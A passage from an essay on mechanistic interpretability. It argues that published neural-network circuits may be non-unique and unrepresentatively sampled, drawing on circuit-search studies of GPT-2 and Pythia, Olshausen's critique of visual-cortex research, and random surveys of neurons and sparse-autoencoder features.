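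L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the explanation's answer to q)

Here D is the penalty for the gap between the two answers. A circuit found from a few hundred prompts is an estimate of this best explanation, and it should be reported with the range of other circuits that fit the evidence about as well. Sometimes no single explanation is best, and more data of the same kind won't help because several explanations would fit even unlimited data equally well. Statisticians call such problems non-identifiable, and Méloux and colleagues think the most common interpretability tasks are among them.

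### Many circuits for one behaviour

In a small enough network, one can test every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each circuit on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read the neurons in each of those 85 circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. An average of 535.8 readings per circuit were consistent with the activations, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

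The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The field's causal criteria therefore supported two different accounts of how the same network computes XOR.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation either. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

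These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and adding a connection that does nothing to a perfect circuit gives another. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the noise they added, so a circuit can easily reproduce it. A language model's behaviour is harder to reproduce, but it also has vastly more subsets of edges to try. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models might escape the problem, and say that anyone who believes this should show why.

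Chen and colleagues looked for the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit that performs the IOI task with everything outside it set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each under 4% of the total, and both gave the right name every time. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

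The penalty is not essential. The circuits still differed greatly across 20 runs of the search that varied only in their random starting points. The percentages below are shares of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges.

| Task | Average circuit | Edges in at least one of 20 circuits | Edges in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two names (IOI) | 3.0% | 20% | 20 edges |
| Completing code documentation | 3.4% | 21% | 39 edges |
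| Matching "this" or "these" to a noun | 1.5% | 10% | 17 edges |

A circuit search finds a small set of edges that is sufficient for a task, which may be fewer than the intact network uses. If any one of a town's 20 bridges could carry all the traffic, an engineer who closes bridges until traffic stops will conclude that the town depends on one bridge, and an engineer who closes them in another order may name a different one. Both have shown that one bridge is enough, but neither has measured how many bridges people use on a normal day. Similarly, a circuit containing 3% of a network's edges shows that those edges are sufficient for the task. The claim that the network's mechanism is sparse also requires evidence that the intact network does the task with those edges and not with the many others that could do it.

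The 20% figure doesn't measure what GPT-2 uses either. Some edges may remain only because the search happened to leave them in. The search can also assemble a mechanism that works in isolation but plays little part in the intact network, and the smallest circuit Chen and colleagues found looks like an example. Its three edges lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

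Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The three edges carry no information that would direct the head's attention. It presumably spreads its attention over the whole sentence and lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice. This method differs from the one Wang and colleagues described. Deleting any one of the three edges from the intact model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but deleting any two reduced it to about 31%, so the edges do matter in combination. Chen and colleagues believe that their alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but showing that each circuit works alone does not establish that.

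A stricter goal also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used another search method, Edge Pruning, to compare two goals for the IOI circuit: picking the right name, and matching the full model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6.4% under the first goal and 34% under the second. Some of the variety therefore comes from setting too loose a goal. But in these tests the stricter goal also produced larger circuits. The average size rose from 320 edges to 499 on the IOI task, and from 1,749 to 3,428 on the code documentation task.

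### One mechanism behind several circuits

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found many circuits for one task, but concluded that the circuits share a mechanism. The models had to copy a sequence, producing D after seeing A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C again. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text, using four bands of word frequency and one mixed condition. They ran three extractions per condition on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

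Running the circuit search again with new words from the same frequency band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands did. In Pythia-1.4b, two circuits from the same band shared roughly 56% of their edges, and two from different bands shared roughly 54%. Rare and common words had at first seemed to have their own circuits, since in the same model the circuits for the rarest band kept 3.2% of the edges and those for the most common band kept 2.5%.

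To test whether the differences affected accuracy, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added those that appeared in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the words for which ACDC had selected the added edges, and by 73 points on the other words. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by 1 point. So the edges that looked specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones.

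To check whether their tests could have missed a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules and confirmed by direct ablation that each rule relied on different components. The tests detected this difference. The researchers also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and in all but the smallest model the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time. This is good evidence that the models copy rare and common words in the same way, at the level of components and the connections between them, but it doesn't exclude differences between features inside a component.

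These results are more favourable to the measurement premise than those of Chen and colleagues. In the four larger models, adding the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. A researcher who repeats the search and keeps the recurring edges can therefore find a stable and fairly small circuit.

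The way researchers test a circuit can make it look smaller than it is. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing edges if any one of them belongs to the circuit. For the strict core in Pythia-1.4b, this lenient test gave an accuracy 85 percentage points higher than a test that kept only the core's own edges. A circuit can therefore get most of its measured performance from edges that nobody counted as part of it. Under a harsher test, which replaced deleted edges with zeros, the larger models' circuits failed almost completely. A circuit that needs plausible background activity from the rest of the network may still be the right explanation of the task, but it can't perform the task on its own.

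### Evidence that the sparsity is in the network

Circuits are not purely a product of the search, because few small sets of edges can do the task, even though more than one can. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets containing the same number of edges, and every circuit performed better than all 100. Deleting the circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to less than half a per cent in the other six.

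Claudia Shi and colleagues had proposed formal tests of this kind in 2024 and applied them to six circuits from the literature. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether any part of the circuit is superfluous. The synthetic circuits, which programmers had deliberately written into a model, met the criteria. Those discovered in trained transformers, including the one for IOI, met them to varying degrees. The synthetic cases show that the criteria can be met when a network contains one clean circuit, which makes the mixed results for trained networks more informative. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of being both sufficient and necessary.

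Arora and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that sparsity comes from the sparse autoencoder. They looked for circuits made of the model's own MLP neurons rather than features learned by an auxiliary network. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked neurons by an estimate of their effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked, and set the others to their average activation. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its preference almost perfectly. The circuits were as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

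Earlier researchers had believed that circuits of neurons were much less sparse. Arora and colleagues traced the difference to two choices of method. Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of MLP blocks, which mix the contributions of many neurons. Measuring the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The usual way of estimating each neuron's effect is noisy in deep models, and replacing it with one that uses a simplified linear version of the network closed the remaining gap. The model was the same throughout, so a poor choice of method can also hide sparsity.

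The agreement between neurons and autoencoder features is some evidence that the sparsity belongs to the network, since it shows that, for this task, the autoencoder's sparsity penalty isn't needed to get a small circuit. The comparison with block outputs is more evidence. If ranking units and discarding the low-ranked ones always produced small circuits, it would have done so for block outputs too, but those circuits were 100 times larger.

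But the two sets of circuits are not independent measurements, because researchers found both with the same sentences, the same logit difference and the same kind of ablation. If the logit difference misses a large part of the computation, both sets leave it out. The ablations also covered only the type of unit under study, so researchers fixed most of the neurons at their average values but left the attention heads working. Subject-verb agreement is also an easy case. It depends on one bit of information, whether the subject is singular or plural, so a few units might be enough under several different descriptions of the activations.

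Even a circuit with few neurons can have many connections. When Arora and colleagues selected edges, starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

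## How circuits come to be analysed, and how the choice distorts the picture

Even if every published circuit describes its network correctly, the circuits could be a poor guide to the rest of those networks, because researchers did not choose them at random. Before a circuit appears in a paper, researchers have picked a model, a behaviour, a set of prompts, a metric and a size threshold. They have also judged the early results worth pursuing and the final ones worth publishing. Any of these choices can favour tidy mechanisms, and the sampling premise depends on how strongly they do.

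### From the choice of model to publication

Circuit researchers have mostly worked on small models whose weights anyone can download. Of the six tasks on which Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, two came from GPT-2 small, two from even smaller language models, and two from tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written to carry out a known algorithm. Such a sample can't include abilities that appear only in larger models. More recent studies use models with billions of parameters but often keep the old tasks. Rai and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on choosing between names, adding numbers, recalling which object is in which box, and completing repeated sequences, all of which earlier circuit papers had used.

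The choice of behaviour probably matters more. Conmy and colleagues say that researchers usually pick a clearly defined behaviour, because a vague one would involve several circuits at once and be harder to interpret. This is a sensible way to keep a project manageable, but it means that ease of interpretation biases the sample before anyone has looked inside the network. Researchers are more likely to study how a model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" than how it keeps the tone of an essay consistent. They also generally leave out tasks on which the model's accuracy is too low, as Rai and colleagues did, so abilities that a model has only half learned are rarely analysed.

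Researchers then write prompts, usually from templates that change only the names or numbers. Following earlier work, Rai and colleagues used only sums in which the operands and the result are each a single token. One-token answers are easy to score, but they leave out whatever the model does to carry a calculation across several tokens. Narrow prompts also hide what else a component does. Because of superposition, one neuron can take part in many features, but if the template activates only one of them, the neuron appears to have a single function.

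A metric reduces the model's output to one number, typically by comparing a right answer with a wrong one. Such a comparison doesn't suit the many points in ordinary text where dozens of next words would be acceptable, so researchers are less likely to find the computations that spread probability over those words.

The metric and the method of ablation also affect which circuit researchers find. ACDC recovered the known IOI circuit less well when Conmy and colleagues had it optimise the logit difference, but on a code documentation task it did well with that task's own metric. On the two compiled transformers, it recovered the circuits perfectly when deleted connections were set to zero, but did poorly when they took their values from other inputs. Conmy and colleagues could tell which settings had worked because they knew the right answers in advance. A researcher studying an unknown circuit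 has no answer to check against, and it's tempting to prefer the settings that give the tidiest result.

Circuit searches usually rank connections by their average effect over all prompts, so size thresholds tend to remove connections that matter only on rare prompts. Suppose one connection has an effect of 0.1 on every prompt, and another has an effect of 1 on 5% of prompts and none on the rest. Their averages are 0.1 and 0.05. A threshold between those values removes the second connection, although it has ten times the effect of the first on the prompts where it matters. Rai and colleagues warn that a search over a whole dataset may only partly recover a mechanism that is used in few of the examples.

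Next comes the decision to continue. Conmy and colleagues describe researchers repeating the whole process with slightly different prompts or a different division of the network "until they are satisfied with the explanation". There is nothing improper about this, since exploring is how people learn about an unfamiliar system. But researchers will tend to revise the prompts if the first results look messy, and to stop revising once the results look tidy. If a messy mechanism had a 10% chance of looking tidy on any one attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance that it would look tidy at least once in ten attempts would be

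1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Attempts on the same behaviour in the same model aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. Readers can't correct for the effect unless they know how many attempts there were.

Finally, it is easier to publish a mechanism than a long, failed search for one. Researchers also test new methods against the circuits that have been published. To score ACDC, Conmy and colleagues needed behaviours for which somebody already had a complete circuit, so that they could check how much of each circuit the program recovered. This test is reasonable, but it can't show how the program performs on mechanisms that all earlier attempts had failed to find.

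### How much a preference for simple mechanisms matters

The effect of these choices on the published sample depends on two discovery rates: the share of simple mechanisms that researchers manage to explain, and the share of complex ones. Odds make the calculation easy. If 30% of mechanisms are simple, the odds of simple to complex are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Then

odds among explained mechanisms = odds among all mechanisms × (discovery rate for simple ÷ discovery rate for complex)

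Suppose that a network has 300 simple mechanisms and 700 complex ones, and that researchers explain 80% of the simple ones and 5% of the complex ones. They would explain 240 simple mechanisms and 35 complex ones, so 87% of the explained mechanisms would be simple, compared with 30% of all mechanisms in the network. Of the 725 unexplained mechanisms, only 60 would be simple.

These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table runs the formula backwards, starting from a sample in which 87% of explained mechanisms are simple, to show how much depends on the rates.

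| Discovery rate for simple ÷ rate for complex | Share of all mechanisms that are simple |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 16 | 30% |
| 50 | 12% |

The same published record could come from a network that is almost entirely simple or from one that is almost entirely complex. Collecting more circuits in the same way wouldn't show which, because the bias depends only on the ratio between the rates at which researchers explain simple and complex mechanisms. If they explained 8% of simple mechanisms and 0.5% of complex ones, instead of 80% and 5%, they would have a tenth as many circuits, and 87% of those would still be simple.

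A ratio of 16 doesn't require anyone to be strongly biased, because the ratios at successive stages multiply. If a simple mechanism were 1.5 times as likely as a complex one to get through each of the seven choices, the overall ratio would be 1.5 to the seventh power, or about 17.

Researchers may not always prefer simple mechanisms. An attention head that always attends to the first token is hardly worth a paper, so the very simplest mechanisms could be under-represented too. Some researchers also look for surprises. Still, those who want a mechanism they can explain have a strong reason to avoid the most tangled ones, so complex mechanisms could largely escape notice. Herbert Simon suspected much the same in 1962 of complex systems that lack a hierarchy.

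A research group could measure its overall success rate by listing 100 behaviours in advance, choosing 20 at random, and reporting every failure. Measuring separate rates for simple and complex mechanisms would be harder, because the group would have to know which failures involved complex mechanisms and which involved simple ones that it had described in the wrong terms.

### What a narrow choice of text hides

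The best-known warning about choosing inputs is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied individual neurons in the model's final layer. For each neuron, they collected the sentences from a dataset that activated it most strongly and looked for what those sentences had in common. Neuron 221, like many others, seemed to respond to a single, simple concept, but the pattern changed when they tested the same neuron on a different dataset. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts that appear in different datasets as "entirely unrelated".

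Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from one dataset tend to occupy their own region of activation space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. A neuron corresponds to a direction in that space. The sentences furthest along that direction within one region are often neighbours, so they share something, but it may have little to do with what the neuron represents overall. Similarly, someone with only a map of Italy, where the northernmost towns are Alpine villages, might think that "north" meant "mountains", although the northernmost towns in Egypt are Mediterranean ports.

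Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish a direction that tracks a concept across all text from one that tracks it only within a dataset. They recommend testing explanations on several datasets. This is good advice, but the next dataset could still show a different pattern.

Neurons that promote one particular next token may be less vulnerable, because they should behave more consistently than neurons with many roles. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied such neurons using texts from the Pile, a large collection built from many smaller datasets. The strongest examples for each pair of neuron and attention head came from at least two of those datasets. The paper notes that a neuron might still reach its maximum only in one kind of text, such as natural language, and that the study did not cover neurons at lower levels of activation.

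In 2023 Dan Friedman and colleagues found a related problem with simplified versions of whole models. They trained small transformers on artificial tasks, including one about matching brackets, and simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools such as dimensionality reduction and clustering. The simplified versions matched the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but less closely on inputs with unfamiliar structures. In some cases the original handled the new inputs and the simplified version did not, and in others the simplified version did better. Testing only on familiar inputs would have missed both kinds of gap.

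In both studies, researchers had settled on one description of a component or model, and different inputs showed its limits. The same can happen with a circuit if the model uses several mechanisms for what looks like one task. Rai and colleagues compared 32 variants of their four tasks, including IOI. One IOI variant adds a third person, and the box variants ask about objects at different positions in the list. A circuit transfers to another variant if it is about as faithful there as that variant's own circuit, allowing for random variation. The table combines their results for GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

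| Task | Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between names (IOI) | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Adding numbers | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs (about a third). The box task supplies three quarters of the pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. It also shows that a circuit can be much less faithful on prompts that look almost the same. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for recalling the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A researcher who asked only about the first object would have found a faithful circuit and had no reason to suspect a problem.

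It's less clear how many distinct mechanisms there are. If only one of two circuits transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may partly overlap. Even the pairs in which neither circuit transferred typically shared 45% of the edges found in either, compared with about 55% for the other pairs. In sequence completion, by contrast, every circuit transferred. The task's variants differed on the surface, but the models seem to have handled them in the same way.

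To avoid merging mechanisms, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, estimates how much each edge contributes to the model's answer on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns of contributions, and extracts a separate circuit for each group. When they gave it a mixture of name and sequence prompts for GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, none of which mixed the two tasks. Circuits from the sequence groups had near-zero faithfulness on almost all the name prompts, and vice versa.

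The sorting worked less well within a single task. For the seven pairs of variants in which neither circuit had transferred, most prompts fell into groups dominated by one variant. In four of these pairs, the groups' circuits also clearly covered different variants, compared with two pairs under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It can evidently detect large differences between mechanisms, but subtle ones are hard to tell from noise, so Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses. The method also sorts only the prompts it receives, so it can't reveal a mechanism that none of them triggers.

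### Cherry-picking, or a reasonable place to start

The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper accused the field of cherry-picking in 2023. Some of his examples came from feature visualisation, which generates an image to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The images in well-known papers often look like recognisable objects. Casper looked at visualisations from a deep layer of another vision network and found them much harder to make out. He said that, in his experience, these were typical.

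Casper made a similar complaint about *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that set out the circuits programme. A large network contains so many combinations of neurons and weights that anyone who searches them will find some that seem to fit a story. The paper presented selected cases without correcting for the number of possibilities. He agreed that its circuits were good hypotheses, but objected that picking components and then telling a story about them is a risky way to draw conclusions.

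Papers rarely explained their choice of task, so Casper thought that some of their results might amount to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives an impressive result. The tasks also had simple solutions that a person could easily think of, such as finding the name that occurs only once, which helps a researcher guess the mechanism. But engineers use neural networks largely for problems that nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program, and people are least likely to guess the mechanisms for those problems. Casper also worried that the habit of showing the best examples would steer the field towards methods that work well in the best case but poorly on average.

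Casper's complaint about selection holds even if every circuit he mentioned is correct. He praised the ablation tests in Wang and colleagues' work on IOI, and said that the studies of curve detectors in a vision model and of modular addition left little room for doubt. He also wanted exploratory work to continue, though he thought it took up too much of the field's effort.

One can reply that sciences usually start with the cases they can solve. Conmy and colleagues point out that researchers had explained some small models on all the inputs they were trained for, but that doing this for a language model was intractable, which is why people study one task at a time. If researchers had insisted on a random sample of behaviours from the beginning, they might have explained nothing, and they would have missed the chance to develop their methods on easier problems.

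Gregor Mendel's work on peas supports this reply, up to a point. He chose traits that came in two clearly distinct forms, such as round and wrinkled seeds. The rules of inheritance he found apply far beyond peas. But most traits aren't like the ones he chose. For example, thousands of genetic variants affect human height. Anyone who used Mendel's seven traits to estimate how many traits depend on a single gene would have been badly wrong.

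Tractable cases can show what kinds of mechanism a network can contain, which is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't justify using them to estimate how common those mechanisms are. The IOI circuit is strong evidence that heads with describable roles can produce part of a transformer's behaviour, but it provides very little evidence about what share of the network works that way.

### A precedent from the visual cortex

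Neuroscientists faced this problem decades earlier. In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began to describe neurons in the visual cortex of cats that responded to bars of light at particular places and angles. Their findings became the basis of the textbook account of the primary visual cortex (V1). In the standard version of that account, a V1 neuron works much like an artificial neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the light in one small patch of the scene, called its receptive field, adjusts the result for the activity of its neighbours, and passes it through a simple non-linear function.

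In his 2004 talk *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, based on a book chapter with David Field, Bruno Olshausen argued that this account rested on biased evidence. The first bias came from how researchers recorded neurons. They typically used a single electrode, which favours neurons that produce large electrical spikes, fire often and respond clearly to whatever is on the screen. Olshausen estimated that this missed 5–10% of neurons because their spikes were too small, another 5–10% because they seemed unresponsive, and 50–60% because they fired too rarely. Allowing for some overlap, he considered 40% a generous estimate of the share of neurons that researchers had adequately sampled.

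Missing the quiet neurons also inflates the average firing rate. Olshausen illustrated this with firing rates that follow an exponential distribution, in which most neurons fire rarely and a few fire a lot. Suppose the true mean is 1 spike per second, and the electrode only detects neurons that fire faster than that. It then detects about 37% of the neurons, and their mean rate is 2 spikes per second, twice the true mean, even though each measurement is accurate.

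The second bias was in the stimuli. Researchers used bars, spots and striped patterns called gratings, because nobody can test all possible images. Even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of brightness allows more than 10^100 of them. Olshausen, Jonathan Baker and colleagues had shown anaesthetised cats films, including *The Big Lebowski*, to get closer to ordinary vision. They mapped each neuron's receptive field with an artificial pattern and used it to predict the neuron's response to the film. The correlation between prediction and response was usually well below 0.5, which means the predictions usually accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the responses.

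Olshausen's third bias concerns theory. Pressure to tell a story encourages researchers to report where a theory fits the data and say less about where it fails. He also asked whether the traditional division of V1 neurons into "simple" and "complex" cells was real or resulted from stimulating them with bars of light.

His estimate of how much researchers understood came from multiplying two numbers:

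share understood = share of neurons sampled × share of their response explained

Multiplying the 40% of neurons sampled by the 30–40% of the variation in their responses that models explained gives 12–16%. Olshausen rounded this to 15%, which leaves the 85% in his title. Both inputs were rough, and some of the studies he cited suggest a lower figure. One group's models explained 20–30% of the variation in responses to natural scenes, which would lower the total to 8–12%.

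The calculation also counts the unsampled 60% of neurons as not understood at all. If they worked like the sampled ones, the standard model would explain 30–40% of the activity across V1, more than twice Olshausen's figure. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether the sampled neurons are representative, and researchers couldn't settle that with more recordings of the usual kind.

Fifteen years later, a much larger survey addressed the question in mice. De Vries, Lecoq and colleagues (2019), in *A large-scale standardized physiological survey reveals functional organization of the mouse visual cortex*, analysed recordings of nearly 60,000 neurons in mice that were shown gratings, photographs and film clips. According to the Allen Institute's press release, *These visual neurons don't work the way scientists thought, study finds*, less than 10% of the neurons behaved as the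 textbook model predicts. About two thirds of the others responded reliably, but in more specialised ways than the classic models predict. The remaining third, roughly 30% of all the neurons, did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment.

In the view of Saskia de Vries, who led the study, the cells that earlier researchers had described exist but make up a very small fraction of the cortex. If the sampling premise failed in interpretability, the published circuits would likewise be correct, but most of the network would work differently.

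The comparison is limited because it spans different species. Hubel and Wiesel studied cats and monkeys, which see most sharply at the centre of their gaze, whereas mice do not. The Allen Institute researchers raised the possibility that mouse vision works quite differently, so their survey of mice can't show that the textbook account describes under 10% of neurons in a cat.

There is some evidence of missed neurons in monkeys too. Sun, Killian and Pezaris (2024), in *More than expected*, recorded from the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the visual cortex. They mostly used electrodes with many contacts and did not adjust them to isolate single neurons. Of the 303 neurons they analysed, 75 had no receptive field that they could map, although most of these still responded to the visual stimulus. Researchers had rarely reported such neurons. The study can't show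 how common these neurons are, because it included them only if they appeared on the same electrode contact as a neuron with a mapped receptive field. The geniculate nucleus is also not part of the cortex, but the finding makes it less likely that the problem is limited to mice.

The neurons that responded to nothing might respond, perhaps in a simple way, to a stimulus that the experiment left out. The mice were also free to run but had no task, and cortical neurons may behave differently when an animal needs to use what it sees. The older experiments, though, may have made neurons look more orderly than they were. *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory* (de Vries, Siegle and colleagues, 2023) points out that much of the foundational work used stimuli that experimenters had adjusted by hand to suit each neuron. Circuit researchers do something similar when they rewrite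 their prompts until a mechanism shows up clearly.

### Where artificial networks differ

Some of these biases are avoidable in an artificial network. Researchers can record every neuron on any input they like, and rarely active neurons are as easy to record as frequently active ones. They can repeat an input exactly and ablate any component without damaging the rest. They also have a complete list of the network's neurons, heads and weights from which to draw a sample (a sampling frame). Hubel and Wiesel had no such list for V1. Drawing a random sample of neurons from GPT-2 takes one line of code, and researchers have begun to run surveys of this kind.

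The bias in stimuli carries over almost unchanged. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible ten-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. A researcher can see everything a neuron does on the chosen prompts and still miss its main role, as the BERT study showed. The bias in theories carries over too, because researchers with access to every activation still have to choose which explanations to look for.

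Choosing neurons at random can over-represent mechanisms that use many neurons, just as searching for tidy circuits can under-represent them. If one mechanism uses 5 neurons and another uses 500, a randomly chosen neuron is 100 times as likely to belong to the larger one. That neuron may also do so little on its own that nobody recognises it as part of a mechanism.

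## What random samples, full surveys and unexplained remainders show

Researchers can avoid hand-picking a sample by listing every unit of some kind and scoring either all of them or a random selection. They have done this for neurons, attention heads and the features of sparse autoencoders, and the results depend heavily on the unit. Most neurons have no known good short explanation, while the typical autoencoder feature scores noticeably better. But an autoencoder reproduces only part of the activations, and sampling its features cannot show whether the rest is simple.

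### Surveys of neurons and attention heads

The largest survey, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron from passages that activated it, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The explanation's score is essentially the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

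Just over 1,000 neurons, about 1 in 300, scored 0.8 or more. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting. The survey covered every neuron, so these results can't be due to which neurons were chosen.

The scoring method might account for some of the low scores. A neuron could score badly because its behaviour is complicated, because it tracks something simple that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 explained it badly. The last certainly happened, since OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its first explanation. More capable models also wrote better explanations on average, so a current model would probably raise many of the 2023 scores.

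The scores also overstated how good the explanations were, because an explanation can correlate well with a neuron's activity and still be wrong about much of it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues put the same explanations through two stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. The first checked whether the neuron was active on all the texts that mention the supposed concept and on no others. The second intervened on the neuron to see whether it carried the concept to the model's output. Even the explanations to which GPT-4 assigned the highest confidence made many errors on the first test, and in the second the neurons they described had little or no causal role in carrying the concept.

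OpenAI's method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. This makes it harder to generalise to larger models from GPT-2 small, where researchers found many of the best-known circuits.

In 2024 Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski and colleagues surveyed all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small by hand, reading the autoencoder features most strongly associated with each one. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. So for most of the named heads in the IOI circuit, a name such as Name Mover probably describes only one of several roles.

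These surveys are evidence against the view that a network is simple when described neuron by neuron or head by head. So is Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's sample of individual weights, most of which had no reliable short rule even in sparse models. A network may still have a simple description in other terms. If networks store features in superposition, a typical neuron should be hard to interpret even when every feature is simple, so sampling features would be a fairer test.

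### Random samples of autoencoder features

In 2023 a team at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on the MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. One member then rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. For each, the rater looked at text from different levels of activation, tried to explain what it represented, and scored how confident, consistent and specific the explanation was. Scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't suggest what the neuron might represent.

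Features also scored higher than neurons in a test using Anthropic's language model Claude. Claude was given an explanation of a feature or neuron and had to pick out the tokens that the feature or neuron makes more likely from a mixture that was half random tokens. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

This is some of the best evidence for the sampling premise, because nobody chose the features for being easy to explain. But it comes from a very small model and a single human rater. The team also left out 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) because they were never or almost never active.

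Random features look less interpretable in a slightly larger model, where the effect of selection is also visible. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units from Pythia-70M from 0 to 100. Some units were drawn at random. Others were the 30 with the most influence on either choosing a verb that agrees with a distant subject or telling professors from nurses by their biographies.

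| How the units were chosen | Mean rating, neurons | Mean rating, SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Most influence on verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Most influence on telling professors from nurses | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Anyone who knew this model's features only through the biography task would overestimate how interpretable they are by almost 29 points. The procedure ranked features by their causal influence, regardless of how clear they were, so the choice of task alone was enough to create this bias. In the training biographies, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, and many of the influential features detect gendered names and pronouns, which are easy to recognise. Tasks that people can describe in a few words tend to depend on features that are also easy to describe.

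The same comparison shows almost no effect for neurons. Perhaps a neuron that matters for a clear task still has so many other roles that knowing the task doesn't help. (Marks and colleagues use "neuron" loosely, for any single coordinate of the activations.) The raters came from a chat group for people interested in AI safety, and an average of 52.8 could come from a mixture of very clear and very unclear features. But the gap between random and selected features is large, and it is one of the few direct measurements of the bias that is assumed absent under the sampling premise.

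A sample of a feature's activations also has to include weak ones as well as strong ones. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One was a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They had another model rate how well the text fitted that description for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The text fitted very well when the activation was strong, but weaker activations included text about other bridges and tourist attractions.

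*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, objects to the name of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, arguing that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. This can be true even if the strongest activations are about the bridge, because weak activations are far more common than strong ones. Templeton and colleagues picked this feature and three others because they were straightforward to interpret, and say that the four don't represent the dictionary as a whole.

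The 2023 team had tried to avoid this problem by dividing each feature's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampling evenly from them. That is much better than looking only at the strongest examples, but it still gives strong activations more weight than their frequency justifies. If 90% of a feature's activity fell in the lowest interval, that interval would supply only about 9% of the sample. The explanations also fitted the lower intervals less well.

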